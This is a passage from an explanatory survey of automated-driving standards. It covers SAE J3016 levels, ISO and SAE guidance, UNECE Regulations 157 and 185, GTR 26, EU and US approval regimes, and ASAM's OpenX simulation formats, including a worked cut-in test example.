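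The joint edition of April 2021 allowed for a remote person in that role. Wendling gives the example of a vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If someone in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, that is remote driving and the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the vehicle is Level 4. Wendling called this one of the hardest issues the group faced. The group also removed much of the North American jargon from the earlier text, which had been written mostly by Americans.

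SAE published a further edition, of 52 pages, in September 2026. It replaces the short names of the levels with descriptions. Level 3, formerly "conditional driving automation", is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. Level 4, formerly "high driving automation", is described as needing no human driving to mitigate risk. SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions, which are in the body of the document.

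### The ISO edition and the standards that rely on it

Because the 2021 text is also ISO/SAE PAS 22736, ISO committees can cite an ISO document for the levels. ISO 34501, on the vocabulary of test scenarios, and ISO 34502, on evaluating safety with scenarios, apply to automated driving systems as the PAS defines them, so they start at Level 3. ISO/TS 5083, the guide to the safety of the whole system, covers only Levels 3 and 4, using the same definitions. A project in Connected Automated Driving's list of standards covers hands-free driving as "partial driving automation", the PAS's name for Level 2. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), on vehicles that coordinate with one another, also refers to the PAS.

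A product's SAE level therefore determines which standards apply to it. A Level 2 feature falls outside all three ISO documents for automated driving systems, no matter how much of the driving it does.

The PAS still contains the 2021 wording it shared with SAE's standard, so it will differ from SAE's current edition until ISO issues its planned successor.

### How a feature gets its level

Engineers can work out a level by answering five questions about a feature:

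1. Does it steer or control speed continuously? Emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with nothing else is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that a driver would have to respond to? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Can it always reach a minimal risk condition without help? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work wherever and whenever a typical driver could manage? If not, it is Level 4, and if so, Level 5.

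A passenger may be unable to tell an SAE Level 2 feature from a Level 3 feature. In a motorway jam, both can keep the car in its lane, follow the car ahead, and stop and move off again without anyone touching the steering wheel. The maker of the Level 2 feature tells the driver to keep watching, because the feature may miss some hazards. The Level 3 feature is designed to handle everything that happens in a jam and to give the person in the driving seat enough warning to take over when the jam clears.

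Then a ladder falls off a lorry in front of both cars. The driver of the first car is responsible for seeing it and braking, while in the second car the system is responsible and the person may be reading. The levels differ even if both systems brake in time. If the second system fails to brake, it has a serious defect but is still Level 3.

Super Cruise, the hands-free system from General Motors, is an example of the first kind. Wendling classes it as Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. The second car would not reach Level 4 just by sometimes pulling over on its own. If its system can stop on a hard shoulder but cannot stop safely on a bridge without one, it still depends on a person.

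A system's level depends on the maker's design intent because, according to SAE International, no set of tests could be complete enough to establish it. A system that drives through a traffic jam for forty minutes without incident could be Level 2 or Level 3, depending on what the maker designed it to handle, including events that may never occur during a test. For the same reason, a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

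This arrangement relies heavily on the maker's word. In late 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its city-street driving software was a Level 2 feature. California's permit and reporting rules for autonomous test vehicles start at Level 3, so they did not apply. J3016 addresses this problem in principle by giving a prototype the level of the product that the maker intends to sell, but nobody outside the company can easily check that intention. Wendling points out that a maker who passes off a Level 2 feature as Level 3 risks serious liability and complaints from competitors, but those pressures do much less to stop a company from claiming too low a level.

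### Criticisms of the levels

An SAE level doesn't indicate how safe a vehicle is. A Level 4 car that crashes often is still Level 4, because poor performance doesn't change the division of roles. SAE's 2021 text warns against calling a feature "unsafe" or "non-compliant" because it falls short of a level's definition, and the 2026 edition adds that the document "is not a safety standard". This criticism therefore applies mainly to people who use the levels as a safety rating. Lawmakers who set legal duties by level still need another way to assess whether a vehicle drives well.

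The second complaint is that people read the scale as a ladder. *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (Božović, 2026) asks what it would take for the American company Waymo's robotaxis to be Level 5, as if that were the next step up. SAE says the numbers are labels and imply no order of merit, sophistication or deployment. Fractions such as 2.5 are wrong for the same reason ("There are no in-betweens!" Wendling said), and so is "Level 2-Plus", a term that several suppliers use for advanced driver support.

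SAE is partly to blame for people misreading the levels as a ranking, because it numbered them from 0 to 5 and used names that ran from "partial" to "high" and "full". J3016 also puts two different things on one scale. Levels 1 to 4 differ in who does which part of the driving, but Levels 4 and 5 divide the driving identically and differ only in where the system can operate. SAE acknowledges in the 2021 edition that it combined the two for simplicity. A robotaxi company might have no commercial reason to leave its cities, so its cars could improve for years without approaching Level 5.

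Levels 2 and 3 cause the most practical trouble because they can feel the same from the driving seat, as in the two cars in the jam. SAE International's *SAE Updates J3016 Automated Driving Graphic* (2019) presented a simpler chart for consumers, and the committee revised it again in 2021. Wendling admitted that the designers never found a correct way to draw the task of watching and responding, which is where Levels 2 and 3 differ. She also described J3016 as an engineering standard that is not really aimed at the public. That seems inconsistent with the document's guiding principles, which include being useful to the media and in public discourse.

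*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. Drivers hear about the levels through the media and consider them when buying a car, but the paper finds a gap between what J3016 explains and what its audiences understand. J3016 also leaves out subjects those audiences need. The paper recommends revising the taxonomy but finds that a clearly better one is hard to propose.

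### Other classifications

Competing classifications already existed when SAE first published J3016. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had sorted automation into five degrees, which correspond roughly to SAE's Levels 0 to 4. In 2013 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, published a scale from 0 to 4 whose top level covered what SAE splits into Levels 4 and 5. The 2016 federal policy replaced NHTSA's scale with SAE's levels.

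More recent proposals mostly start from the role of the person in the car. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, classifies systems by whether drivers must watch the road and whether they must keep their hands on the wheel. The safety engineer Philip Koopman proposes four modes: assistive, supervised, autonomous and testing. A separate testing mode would avoid labelling a car "Level 4" when it needs constant human supervision.

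In 2020, BASt researchers instead separated functions that warn the driver, functions that drive continuously and functions that intervene briefly in an emergency. The last category covers emergency braking, which J3016 leaves outside its scale. SAE's 2021 edition lists their paper among its references. Elisabeth Shi co-wrote both that paper and *A Taxonomic Odyssey*.

The eyes-and-hands scheme is clearer than J3016 for telling drivers what to do. Engineers, however, also need to know who responds to a failure and whether a vehicle can reach a safe stop without anyone's help, and the SAE definitions are more precise on both points. A carmaker could reasonably use J3016 in its contracts and simpler words on the dashboard.

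### Guidance on road trials and system design

In March 2018, a prototype automated car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers inadequately. Safety drivers have to stay alert, often for hours, while the system does nearly all the driving.

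J3018 is SAE's guidance for road trials of prototype Level 3 to 5 systems. It recommends that companies select and train test drivers, consider their workload, and try a system on closed courses before using it on public roads. It does not cover remotely supervised trials. SAE first issued it in 2015. The retailer Standards.ie lists an earlier version as guidelines for "Safe On-Road Testing", while later editions use the weaker phrase "Safety-Relevant Guidance".

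J3131 (2022) defines terms for a reference architecture, a generic plan of the functional parts of an automated driving system and how they fit together. A carmaker and a software supplier can use it to call the same part by the same name. It does not require anyone to build a system in a particular way. Wendling called J3016 the "Constitution" of the field and J3131 one of the more detailed documents that have to agree with it.

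J3206, an SAE Information Report published in 2021, collects safety principles from existing publications, including US government policy, a UN working paper and *Safety First for Automated Driving*, the eleven-company paper that ISO also drew on. The report sorts and defines the principles for developers to consider, and lets each company decide how to meet them.

SAE's most practical advice comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded with an SAE affiliate in 2019. Other developers and vehicle makers joined later. The consortium's members are companies rather than individual experts. It publishes short "best practices", each usually covering one problem.

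| Year | Subject | What the consortium asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Safety drivers | Select, train and supervise them systematically |
| 2020 | Operational design domain | Describe operating conditions in a common vocabulary |
| 2020 | Passengers in an emergency | Give them a way to interrupt the trip |
| 2020 | Data collection | Record what investigators need to analyse a crash |
| 2020 | Police, fire and ambulance crews | Prepare them to deal with a driverless vehicle |
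| 2021 | Safety metrics | Track crashes, traffic violations and safe driving behaviour |
| 2021 | Safety management | Make safety a matter for the whole organisation |
| 2021 | Driving competence | Evaluate the behaviours that the vehicle needs where it operates |

### Pass marks, audits and compliance

Companies that follow this guidance set their own thresholds. The practice on safety metrics specifies what to measure but not what crash rate would be too high. J3018 likewise sets no score that a test driver must reach, and J3206 sets no threshold at which a principle counts as satisfied.

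None of the SAE documents requires an outside auditor, or even the independent assessor that ISO 26262 calls for at its higher safety integrity levels. A developer can say it follows J3018 without anyone examining its training records.

SAE also does not require compliance, and the notice in its technical reports makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether a document suits a particular purpose. The companies that write the consortium's advice are largely the ones that will follow it. They know the work and seem able to agree quickly, having produced eight publications in about two years, but they have little reason to approve a pass mark that one of them would fail.

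Governments can add the obligations that SAE's voluntary guidance lacks. California requires companies to get a permit for testing on public roads and to train their test drivers. It uses SAE's levels to decide which vehicles these rules cover.

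## UNECE: binding requirements and approval before sale

California uses permits to control who may run prototypes on its roads. In countries that apply UN Regulations, a government authority also decides whether a finished type of vehicle may go on sale. The case for this power is that carmakers keep their hazard analyses and test records confidential. Cyclists cannot read these documents or choose which cars overtake them, so someone with legal powers and nothing to gain from the sale has to examine the documents and the car on their behalf.

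The authority also needs to apply the same requirements to every carmaker, so that approval does not depend only on whether an official finds a company persuasive. Another country can then accept the approval without repeating the work, because its own authority would have applied the same text. This lets a carmaker go through approval once for dozens of markets.

The drawback is that governments have to agree on what a system must do before anyone can approve it. For automated driving, they started with a plan in 2019 and then regulated one narrow function.

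### The 2019 framework document

China, the European Union, Japan and the United States submitted the plan together, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019). Because the United States and China are outside the 1958 Agreement, the programme's requirements had to work under two legal systems.

WP.29 adopted the framework document in June 2019. In slides for a UN audience, François Guichard (2020), secretary of GRVA, the forum's working party on automated vehicles, describes it as a guide for the forum's groups and a way to manage their programme. The document's safety vision is that automated vehicles must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths or injuries, and a table in it links each planned activity to a safety principle.

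One group of experts then worked on what automated driving systems must do, and another on how to check that they do it. Their results went into the UN rules of 2026. Regulation 157 came earlier because an older group working on automated steering had already started on it.

### Regulation 157: one function on one kind of road

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems. Once the driver switches the system on, it steers and controls speed within the lane for long periods without further input. WP.29 adopted the regulation on 24 June 2020, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

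The original text of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allowed the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It applied only to passenger cars and limited the system to 60 km/h, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an entry for an industry proposal to include lorries and buses, explains that the drafters left out heavier vehicles to meet their deadline.

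The requirements fall into five groups.

| Part of Regulation 157 | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| System safety and fail-safe response | Do all the driving, keep a safe distance, avoid crashes, and stop if the driver does not take over |
| Human-machine interface | Show clearly whether the system is on, and check that the driver is belted in and available |
| Detection and response | Sense the car's own lane and the lanes on either side |
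| Data storage | Record when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over |
| Cybersecurity and software updates | Meet the UN regulations on those subjects (155 and 156) |

Some of these requirements are broad, such as that the system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision and must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. Others set exact values. The minimum distance to the car in front is the automated car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which grows from 1.1 seconds at 10 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, this distance is 26.7 metres. The sensors must detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. A car braking from 60 km/h at 5 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, which leaves 18 metres, or just over a second, for the system to react.

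### What the authority tests and what it audits

A manufacturer seeks approval from the authority of any country that applies the regulation. It submits documents that describe the system and provides a representative vehicle. A technical service, a test house working for the authority, then examines both.

The technical service drives the car on a test track to check specific claims by the maker, such as how far ahead the sensors can detect a road user. The test specifications are annexed to the regulation.

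The audit covers what track tests cannot show. The current text of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the maker to demonstrate, during an inspection of its safety approach, that it meets the safety requirements, "in particular for conditions not tested". The technical service examines how the maker dealt with component failures and with situations that the system might misjudge. These two topics roughly match the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a company that has followed both standards already has much of the material for the audit.

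Several requirements depend on documents alone, because a few hours of track testing could not establish whether they are met. The maker lists the types of situation in which the system will ask the driver to take over, and explains how the system behaves after a severe failure. It must also have a process for keeping the system safe over its lifetime.

If the car passes, the authority gives the type an approval number and notifies the other countries that apply the regulation. Each vehicle carries a mark with the letter E and the number of the approving country, usually near its data plate.

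In December 2021 Germany's vehicle authority gave the first approval under Regulation 157 to Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a system for the S-Class saloon that drives at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of German motorway. The regulation leaves it to national traffic law to determine what the person in the driving seat may do while the system drives, so watching a film may be legal in only one of two countries where the same system can be sold.

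### The 2022 amendment

In June 2022 WP.29 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, with effect from January 2023. At the higher speed, sensors must detect obstacles from much farther away, because a car needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, nearly five times as far as from 60 km/h at the same braking rate.

The amended regulation handles this with two maximum speeds. The maker declares the highest speed at which the system works in the best conditions. While driving, the system sets a lower limit according to the weather and what its sensors can detect. A car approved for 130 km/h might therefore have to slow to 80 km/h in heavy rain.

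The text also sets out the steps of a lane change. The system switches on the indicators, suspends lane keeping, crosses the marking, resumes lane keeping and switches the indicators off. It can change lanes in ordinary traffic or when a driver has ignored a request to take over. After an ignored request, the car may reach a hard shoulder or refuge area, which is usually a better place to stop than a live motorway lane. Cars that can change lanes have "LC" added to their approval marks.

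The original collision rule required the car to stop after any collision it could detect. The newer one requires that, after any collision a competent and careful driver would notice, the vehicle respond as national traffic rules specify. By then the regulation also covered goods vehicles and buses.

In September 2026 GRVA adopted further amendments to Regulation 157 on safety management and on using the system in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Use across territories matters because mutual recognition lets a car be sold in many countries, while the system has to follow the traffic rules of whichever country it is driving in.

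### Beyond the motorway: the EU regulation of 2022

Regulation 157 does not cover city streets, junctions or roads where cyclists share the carriageway. It also requires a belted driver who can take over, so a driverless robotaxi cannot be approved under it.

The EU was the first to fill part of that gap for its own market. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the automated driving systems of "fully automated vehicles", which need no driver. It applies to three uses:

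- carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does;
- travelling between fixed points on a predefined route, called "hub-to-hub";
- automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a predefined car park.

Some of these vehicles also have a driver's seat and manual controls. They may switch between human and automated driving only when stationary, which avoids the handover at speed that Regulation 157 covers. Staff on board or in an operations centre may help but may not drive.

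The Commission considered performance requirements and tests insufficient on their own for systems this complex. It therefore also requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, operate a safety management system, and report how the vehicles perform in use. The authority has criteria for judging the manufacturer's test results, including those from simulation.

EU approval allows a maker to sell the vehicles, but each member state still decides whether and where they may operate. No country has to designate areas or routes, so a maker could have EU approval for a robotaxi and find no city where it may operate.

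The scheme for small production runs, which exempts these vehicles from some of the usual rules, also limits registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year across the EU. The European Commission had planned to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts with valet parking, where systems are ready for large-scale production and new UN rules on steering and braking have removed an obstacle.

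Like ISO's tests for low-speed shuttles, the requirements for valet parking can be strict because the task is so limited. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path in the direction of travel. Testers take the smallest object the system must detect and place it behind a bend, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. Nobody has proposed requiring a robotaxi to avoid every collision in city traffic, where another driver can cause a crash that no car could avoid.

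### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, in two documents with the same technical requirements. Governments voted on each document separately. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) under the 1998 Agreement, so only approvals under the 1958 Agreement carry mutual recognition.

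More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on Regulation 185, and all who voted supported it, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The vote on GTR 26 was also by consensus. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Russia, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

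The new rules require the maker to state the operational design domain and show that the system is safe there, rather than listing permitted uses as the EU regulation does. Siddartha Khastgir, an automated-driving researcher, called this approach "use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The same regulation can cover a robotaxi, a motorway lorry and a private car that drives itself in traffic jams.

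| Document | In force | Vehicles | Driving covered | Must a person be ready to take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, original | January 2021 | Passenger cars | Motorway-type roads, one lane, up to 60 km/h | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157, amended | January 2023 | Passenger and goods vehicles | The same roads, up to 130 km/h, with lane changes | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | September 2022 | Passenger and goods vehicles | Predefined areas, fixed routes, car parks | No |
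| UN Regulation 185 | Expected January 2027 | Passenger and goods vehicles, light four-wheelers | Whatever operational design domain the maker can justify | Depends on the feature |
| GTR 26 | When a country puts it into national law | Passenger and goods vehicles | As for Regulation 185 | Depends on the feature |

The new rules require manufacturers to have a safety management system, meaning the organisation, procedures and responsibilities by which a company controls risk from development to the end of a vehicle's life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an American law firm's analysis of the draft that GRVA approved in January, describes periodic independent audits of this system, some internal and some external.

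The second and more important requirement is the safety case. The maker sets out its safety claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence, and concludes that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. For example, a company claiming that its robotaxi can handle roadworks would have to say which kinds of roadworks it considered, what could go wrong at each, how the vehicle responds, and which simulations, track tests and road tests support this. An assessor can then check the file for what happens when a worker waves the car through a red light.

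Manufacturers must also show that their test environments are credible, equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data, and monitor and report on performance after sale. The general standard is that the system should drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

The rules classify features by whether they depend on a user. An ADSF-1 feature may prompt a "fallback user" to take over, as a Level 3 traffic-jam system does. An ADSF-2 feature must operate without one, even if people are in the vehicle. Like SAE's levels, these types apply to features, not whole vehicles.

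An SAE paper of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), corrected a draft passage that suggested ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard than the other kind when they reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN term for a minimal risk condition. Both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain.

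Older vehicle regulations also had to change, since many were written for vehicles with a driver and controls. The forum adopted amendments to about 90 of them at the same meeting, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Without these changes, a car with no steering wheel could pass the new regulation but fail an old one.

### When the new rules take effect

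Sources disagree on when the regulation takes effect. UN News said roughly one month after the June vote, while Guichard told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The treaty notice, United Nations (2026), supports Guichard's date. It is dated 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect when the six-month objection period ends on 30 January 2027, unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object.

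Until then, no authority can grant an approval under Regulation 185. The European Commission (2025) explains in a legislative proposal that the EU approval system uses UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules.

GTR 26 has had its formal status since 24 June, when the parties entered it in the Global Registry of the 1998 Agreement.

### Type approval and American self-certification

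In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, so a company can sell a new design without waiting for an authority to review it or for governments to agree on a regulation that covers it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

No US federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so a manufacturer has no driving requirement to certify against. It can certify that the brakes and lights comply, but regulators and courts examine the quality of the driving only through state permits, investigations and lawsuits. Under type approval, a manufacturer must show an approval authority that the system meets the requirements before selling the vehicle.

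The American standards are, however, the more precise of the two. By law they must be specific and objective, so that a company can test its own vehicle and anyone else can repeat the test. Sidley points out that GTR 26 sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. An assessor can judge whether a vehicle is "free from unreasonable risk", but a company certifying itself would have to make that judgment about its own vehicle. GTR 26 is therefore hard to fit into American law partly because of its form, and would be even if NHTSA agreed with all of its content.

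NHTSA helped write the rules. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), published on 23 January, gave the public thirty days to comment on whether the requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with existing American standards, how they might affect innovation, and what data supported or challenged them. The notice also states that a country that concludes it cannot adopt the text sends WP.29 a written explanation.

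The United States voted for the UN text in June, though the law firm Sidley had predicted that it "almost certainly" would not copy the text into its regulations. On 31 July NHTSA instead opened a docket to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments due by 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. American companies may therefore be asked for much the same evidence as their European competitors, but nobody would be required to approve it. Congress could change that with the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026 that would expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles.

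Australia and China do not fit fully into either group. Australia is a party to the 1958 Agreement but does not issue type approvals. China told GRVA in January that its national regulation follows the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

### How much the assessor decides

A serious objection to the new UN rules is that two authorities may disagree about whether the same car's safety case shows the absence of unreasonable risk, whereas they should get the same result when they measure a prescribed 26.7-metre gap. A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

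Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer can choose where to apply and the other parties have to accept the approval, so the least demanding authority could in effect set the level of strictness for all of them. Switzerland asked in January whether certain powers in the draft also belonged to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that the relevant paragraph applied only to the authority that grants the approval. The drafting group has since added a review of the mutual recognition provisions to its list of future work.

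Some basic terms are still unsettled. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed clarifying "suitably engaged", the condition a user must meet before taking back control, to require that the user can physically reach the controls and has responded properly to the handover. An earlier proposal, from the organisation Sentient Futures, would have counted animals as road users. The draft already required systems to handle animal behaviour. Some experts asked whether the wider definition would oblige a car to respond to insects.

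The forum's main response is a guidance and interpretation document that GRVA submitted for WP.29's session of 16–20 November 2026. It goes through the regulations in order, from definitions to monitoring after sale, and covers what evidence a manufacturer should provide. It is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the text in the same way. GRVA has also set up workshops on putting the rules into practice, as it did earlier for the cybersecurity regulation. The first workshop met on 15 October.

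This should remove many of the smaller disagreements, but it cannot remove the larger ones, because the guidance explains the requirements "without introducing new obligations", as GlobalAutoRegs says of the May draft. An authority can therefore accept weaker evidence than the guidance suggests without breaking the regulation. The drafters also left out some explanations they could not yet agree on. In April, experts recommended dropping a passage on how ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 vehicles differ in reaching a mitigated risk condition, because the group had not fully explored this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

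The alternative was to wait for pass marks, which nobody has yet written for a robotaxi in a large city. The UN rules at least require someone outside the company to read the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale, which neither ISO's standards nor SAE's guidance can compel. The value of this review will depend on whether approval authorities can hire people who can find the weak points in a safety case.

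The drafting group expects to revise the text soon. Its mandate runs for three more years, and it foresees at least two rounds of amendments. Subjects missing from the first version include remote assistance, connectivity, signals to people outside the vehicle, and a common way to describe operational design domains.

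## ASAM: file formats for exchanging tests

Much of the evidence in a robotaxi's safety case under the new UN rules will probably come from simulation. A company might report that its vehicle coped with 10,000 simulated cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. If the roads, the other cars' movements and the sensor data exist only in the company's own format, an assessor cannot rerun any of these tests, and a competitor cannot find out whether its own vehicle would have done better.

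ASAM standardises the data first. Engineers must be able to move a test from one simulator to another before anyone can repeat it or compare the results, so they need a common format for tests. Common formats also save money, because a carmaker that buys its simulator, sensor models and road maps from different firms would otherwise pay for a converter between each pair. ASAM cites BMW and the supplier Aptiv as examples of companies that use its formats, for purposes such as building virtual roads, recreating situations from recorded drives and testing electronic control units.

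### What each format contains

ASAM took over three existing formats, OpenDRIVE, OpenCRG and OpenSCENARIO, in late 2018. ASAM (2020) announced its first releases of OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO about a year after its project groups started work. ASAM has since added other formats and calls the family OpenX.

| Format | What it describes | ASAM releases, 2018–2022 | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
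| OpenDRIVE | Roads, lanes, signs and signals | 1.6 (March 2020), 1.7 (2021) | 1.9.0 (May 2026) |
| OpenCRG | Road surface | 1.2 (planned for late 2020) | 2.0.0 (January 2026) |
| OpenSCENARIO 1.x, now OpenSCENARIO XML | Exact manoeuvres | 1.0 (March 2020), 1.1 (March 2021), 1.2 (2022) | 1.4.0 (May 2026) |
| OpenSCENARIO 2.0, now OpenSCENARIO DSL | Types of situation, with limits on how they can vary | 2.0 (July 2022) | 2.2.0 (March 2026) |
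| Open Simulation Interface (OSI) | Messages during a simulation | 3.3 (March 2021), 3.4 (November 2021), 3.5 (July 2022) | 3.7.0 (July 2024) |
| OpenLABEL | Labels for sensor data and scenarios | 1.0 (November 2021) | 1.0.0 |

An OpenDRIVE file is a road map for simulators; trees and buildings need other formats. Engineers draw the map in an editor, convert it from map data or derive it from a scan of a real road. According to ASAM (2026), the core of every road is a reference line, to which the lanes and the height profile attach. The file can give a sign's position as a distance along this line and a distance to one side of it. It also links each lane to the lane that continues it on the next road, so that simulated traffic can follow a route.

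OpenCRG stores a road surface as a grid of cells along a line. Each cell holds a number, usually the height taken from a precise scan, but it can also be the friction. Simulators use this data to calculate how a pothole shakes the suspension or how well a tyre grips. ASAM (2026) supplies the format with software libraries that read and evaluate the files. An OpenDRIVE road can point to an OpenCRG file, as ASAM's *Road CRG surface* explains, which keeps the bulky surface data out of the map.

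OpenSCENARIO 1.x describes what moves. The engineer writes a storyboard made up of events and actions. An event sets when something happens, for example when the distance to another car falls to 30 metres, and an action sets what happens, such as a lane change. A simulator reads the file and moves the vehicles accordingly. Every parameter in the file must have a value, so the file by itself describes one exact run, which ASAM (2022) calls a concrete scenario.

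OpenSCENARIO 2.0 is a programming language in which an engineer can describe a situation in general terms and add constraints, for instance that the other car must be slower. ASAM calls this description an abstract scenario. Software then looks for speeds, distances and a stretch of road that satisfy the constraints. A logical scenario falls between the abstract scenario and one with specific values, and ASAM's *Terms and definitions* describes it as giving a range of values for some parameters. Engineers can also use the language to measure coverage, meaning how much of the possible variation the tests have tried. For example, a team that has run 10,000 cut-ins could discover that none happened at high speed.

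The Open Simulation Interface carries messages while a simulation runs. The simulator sends the exact position of every object in a message called GroundTruth. A sensor model turns this into SensorData, which contains only what a particular radar or camera would have detected, and the driving function works from that. Other messages direct the simulated road users and report where they went. ASAM's *Proposal Workshop* on sensor simulation found that the messages do not cover some of the physics that the most detailed models need, such as raw radar waveforms. For those models, ASAM's (2024) promise that the interface can connect any sensor to any driving function and any simulator is too optimistic.

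OpenLABEL is a format for labelling recorded data. People or software mark the objects in camera, radar and lidar recordings, and the resulting file contains boxes and labels, which can also cover actions and the relations between objects. The format includes standard tags for scenarios, so a team can search a library for cut-ins in rain. ASAM (2021) developed it because each organisation had its own categories, which made sharing data very difficult. ASAM also argues that these differences could cause casualties when two automated vehicles meet. This is less convincing, since two cars can avoid each other without using the same labels.

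### A cut-in, file by file

In one test, an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when a slower car ahead pulls out in front of it from the lane to its right. UN Regulation 157 includes a version of this test. In ASAM's formats, the description of the test would be split across several files.

| Part of the test | Where it sits |
|---|---|
| Three lanes, a gentle bend, lane markings and signs | OpenDRIVE file |
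| Worn, slippery asphalt in the middle lane | OpenCRG file, which the OpenDRIVE file points to |
| Starting positions, the slower car's speed, the lane change and the rain | OpenSCENARIO XML file |
| The speeds, gaps and lane-change times to try | Parameter distribution file, which accompanies the scenario file |
| What the radar detects at each moment | OSI messages |
| The tags "cut-in" and "motorway" | OpenLABEL file |

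In the scenario file, the slower car travels at 80 km/h and changes lanes over three seconds once the automated car is 30 metres behind. This file alone produces one run. The engineer then adds a parameter distribution file with four speeds (60, 70, 80 and 90 km/h), five gaps (20 to 60 metres, in steps of ten) and three lane-change times (three, four and five seconds). These values override the defaults in the scenario file, and their combinations give 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 concrete runs.

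The runs vary widely in difficulty. If the other car pulls out 60 metres ahead at 90 km/h, the automated car would take almost 22 seconds to reach it without braking. If the other car pulls out 20 metres ahead at 60 km/h, it would take 1.8 seconds. If the system needs one second to react, the gap is down to 8.9 metres when braking starts, and the car must brake at about 7 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. Most cars can do that on dry asphalt, but perhaps not on the surface in this OpenCRG file.

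Sixty runs take little effort, but ten values for each of five parameters would give 100,000. In OpenSCENARIO 2.0 the engineer would write only that the other car starts ahead in a neighbouring lane, drives more slowly, and ends up in the automated car's lane, 20 to 60 metres away. Software could then place the cut-in on any suitable motorway, choose the values and report the coverage. But a second user may get different runs from the same description. ASAM (2022) warns that this becomes more likely as a scenario becomes more abstract. A company that wants an assessor to see one particular failure should therefore save the concrete values as well.

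In *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, Gamage and Gamage (2026) give an example script in which a lorry overtakes an automated car, cuts in and brakes sharply, so that the car has to change lanes. The script defines the lorry's speed relative to the car's, and one distance as a multiple of another, so changing one number adjusts the rest. They estimate that a scenario takes 20 to 50 lines in this language and 150 to 300 in XML. However, their script names a map and vehicle models that belong to CARLA, an open-source simulator, and places an obstacle at fixed coordinates on that map. Running it in another simulator would require replacing those parts.

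### The study group report of 2022

Each format covers one piece of a test. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, which ASAM published in February 2022, describes how the pieces fit together. ASAM's Test Specification Study Group wrote the report, with members from test houses, carmakers, software firms and test-data specialists.

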